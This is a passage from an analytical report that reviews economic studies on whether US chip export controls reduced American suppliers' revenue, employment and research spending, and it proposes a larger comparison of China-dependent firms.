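Singapore's equipment exports rose too, but some of those machines probably came from American toolmakers' factories there. The increases in European and Japanese exports are better evidence that foreign toolmakers benefited, and they fit the growth in ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to China.

*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025) provides the best evidence of harm to research itself. The three economists at Peking University followed American suppliers of Chinese companies on the Entity List. After the listings, the suppliers' revenue and employment fell, their patents lost value and other inventors cited those patents less. The suppliers' research spending did not change significantly as a share of sales. If the share stayed the same while sales fell, they spent less on research in dollars than they otherwise would have, which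 is how the industry said the harm would come about.

The study is an early draft, which its authors call "very preliminary". Across the suppliers' industries, research fell as a share of sales although revenue did not change significantly, so lost sales cannot explain the cuts. Something else may have been happening in those industries at the time, and it could have affected the suppliers too. The economists also estimated the value of patents from share prices, so the fall in patent value may partly repeat the fall in the companies' shares.

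Liu and colleagues' event study agrees closely with the New York Fed's. In a later conference poster, they report that the shares of 160 American suppliers did 2.9% worse than predicted around the listings, while those of the listed companies' Chinese suppliers did 3.5% better. Investors evidently expected Chinese companies to take over some of the business. Both teams took their supplier data from the same company, so their American samples overlap heavily and the two results are not fully independent.

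*Export controls and innovation performance* (Anwar, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also examined the Entity List. According to Bonnet and colleagues, the paper found that innovation rose at listed Chinese companies that relied on American imports and fell at their American suppliers.

There is still little evidence on the October 2022 rules. In *The Implications of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Compton (2026) compared companies before and after the rules and found no significant effect on research spending or on intangible assets such as patents. This is an undergraduate thesis, and its result does not rule out an effect. Like Schumacher's study, though, it found no sign of a large fall.

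Most of the evidence of harm comes from the Entity List, and most of the evidence against it comes from the broader 2022 rules, even though those rules were much stricter. Timing probably explains this. The Entity List grew during years when many suppliers had no other customers to replace the ones they lost, while the 2022 rules arrived just before a shortage of AI chips.

### Companies without an AI boom

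If the AI boom has been hiding the damage from export controls, that damage should be visible at companies that sold a lot to China and little to AI data centres. The New York Fed study comes closest to testing this because most of its data predate the boom, and it found lower revenue, profit and employment. The industry can fairly cite these findings as a sign of what the 2022 rules would have done in an ordinary market.

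But few of those suppliers depended heavily on China. Chinese companies made up 9% of an affected supplier's customers on average, and no more than about 12% in three-quarters of cases. These are shares of customers, not revenue, so a single Chinese customer could still have mattered a great deal. Crosignani and colleagues report average effects and do not separate out the suppliers that earned most of their money in China.

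The restrictions the United States placed on exports of certain goods to Russia in 2014 provide another case without an AI boom. According to *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a study on the US Census Bureau's website, the affected American companies went on to export less of their other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. A company that loses one market may no longer find it worthwhile to run an export business of the same size. Because the finding concerns other goods and another market, it is a reason to take the chip industry's warning seriously but not evidence that the warning came true.

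A better test would compare chipmakers and toolmakers that had similar sales to AI customers but different shares of revenue from China. If the industry is right, the companies that depended more on China should have increased research spending more slowly after 2022, and the gap should have widened after the stricter rules of December 2024. If their spending kept pace, the AI boom could not be the reason, because both groups had similar sales to AI customers.

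Such a comparison needs far more than 30 companies. *Geoeconomic Pressure* (Maggiori, 2026) describes a way to get them. Maggiori used language models to read 1.2 million earnings calls and analysts' reports and record, for each, whether export controls had affected the company and whether its investment had risen or fallen. This is Schumacher's method on a much larger scale. It still relies on what managers and analysts choose to mention, but with that many documents one could separate the companies that sell to AI customers from those that do not.
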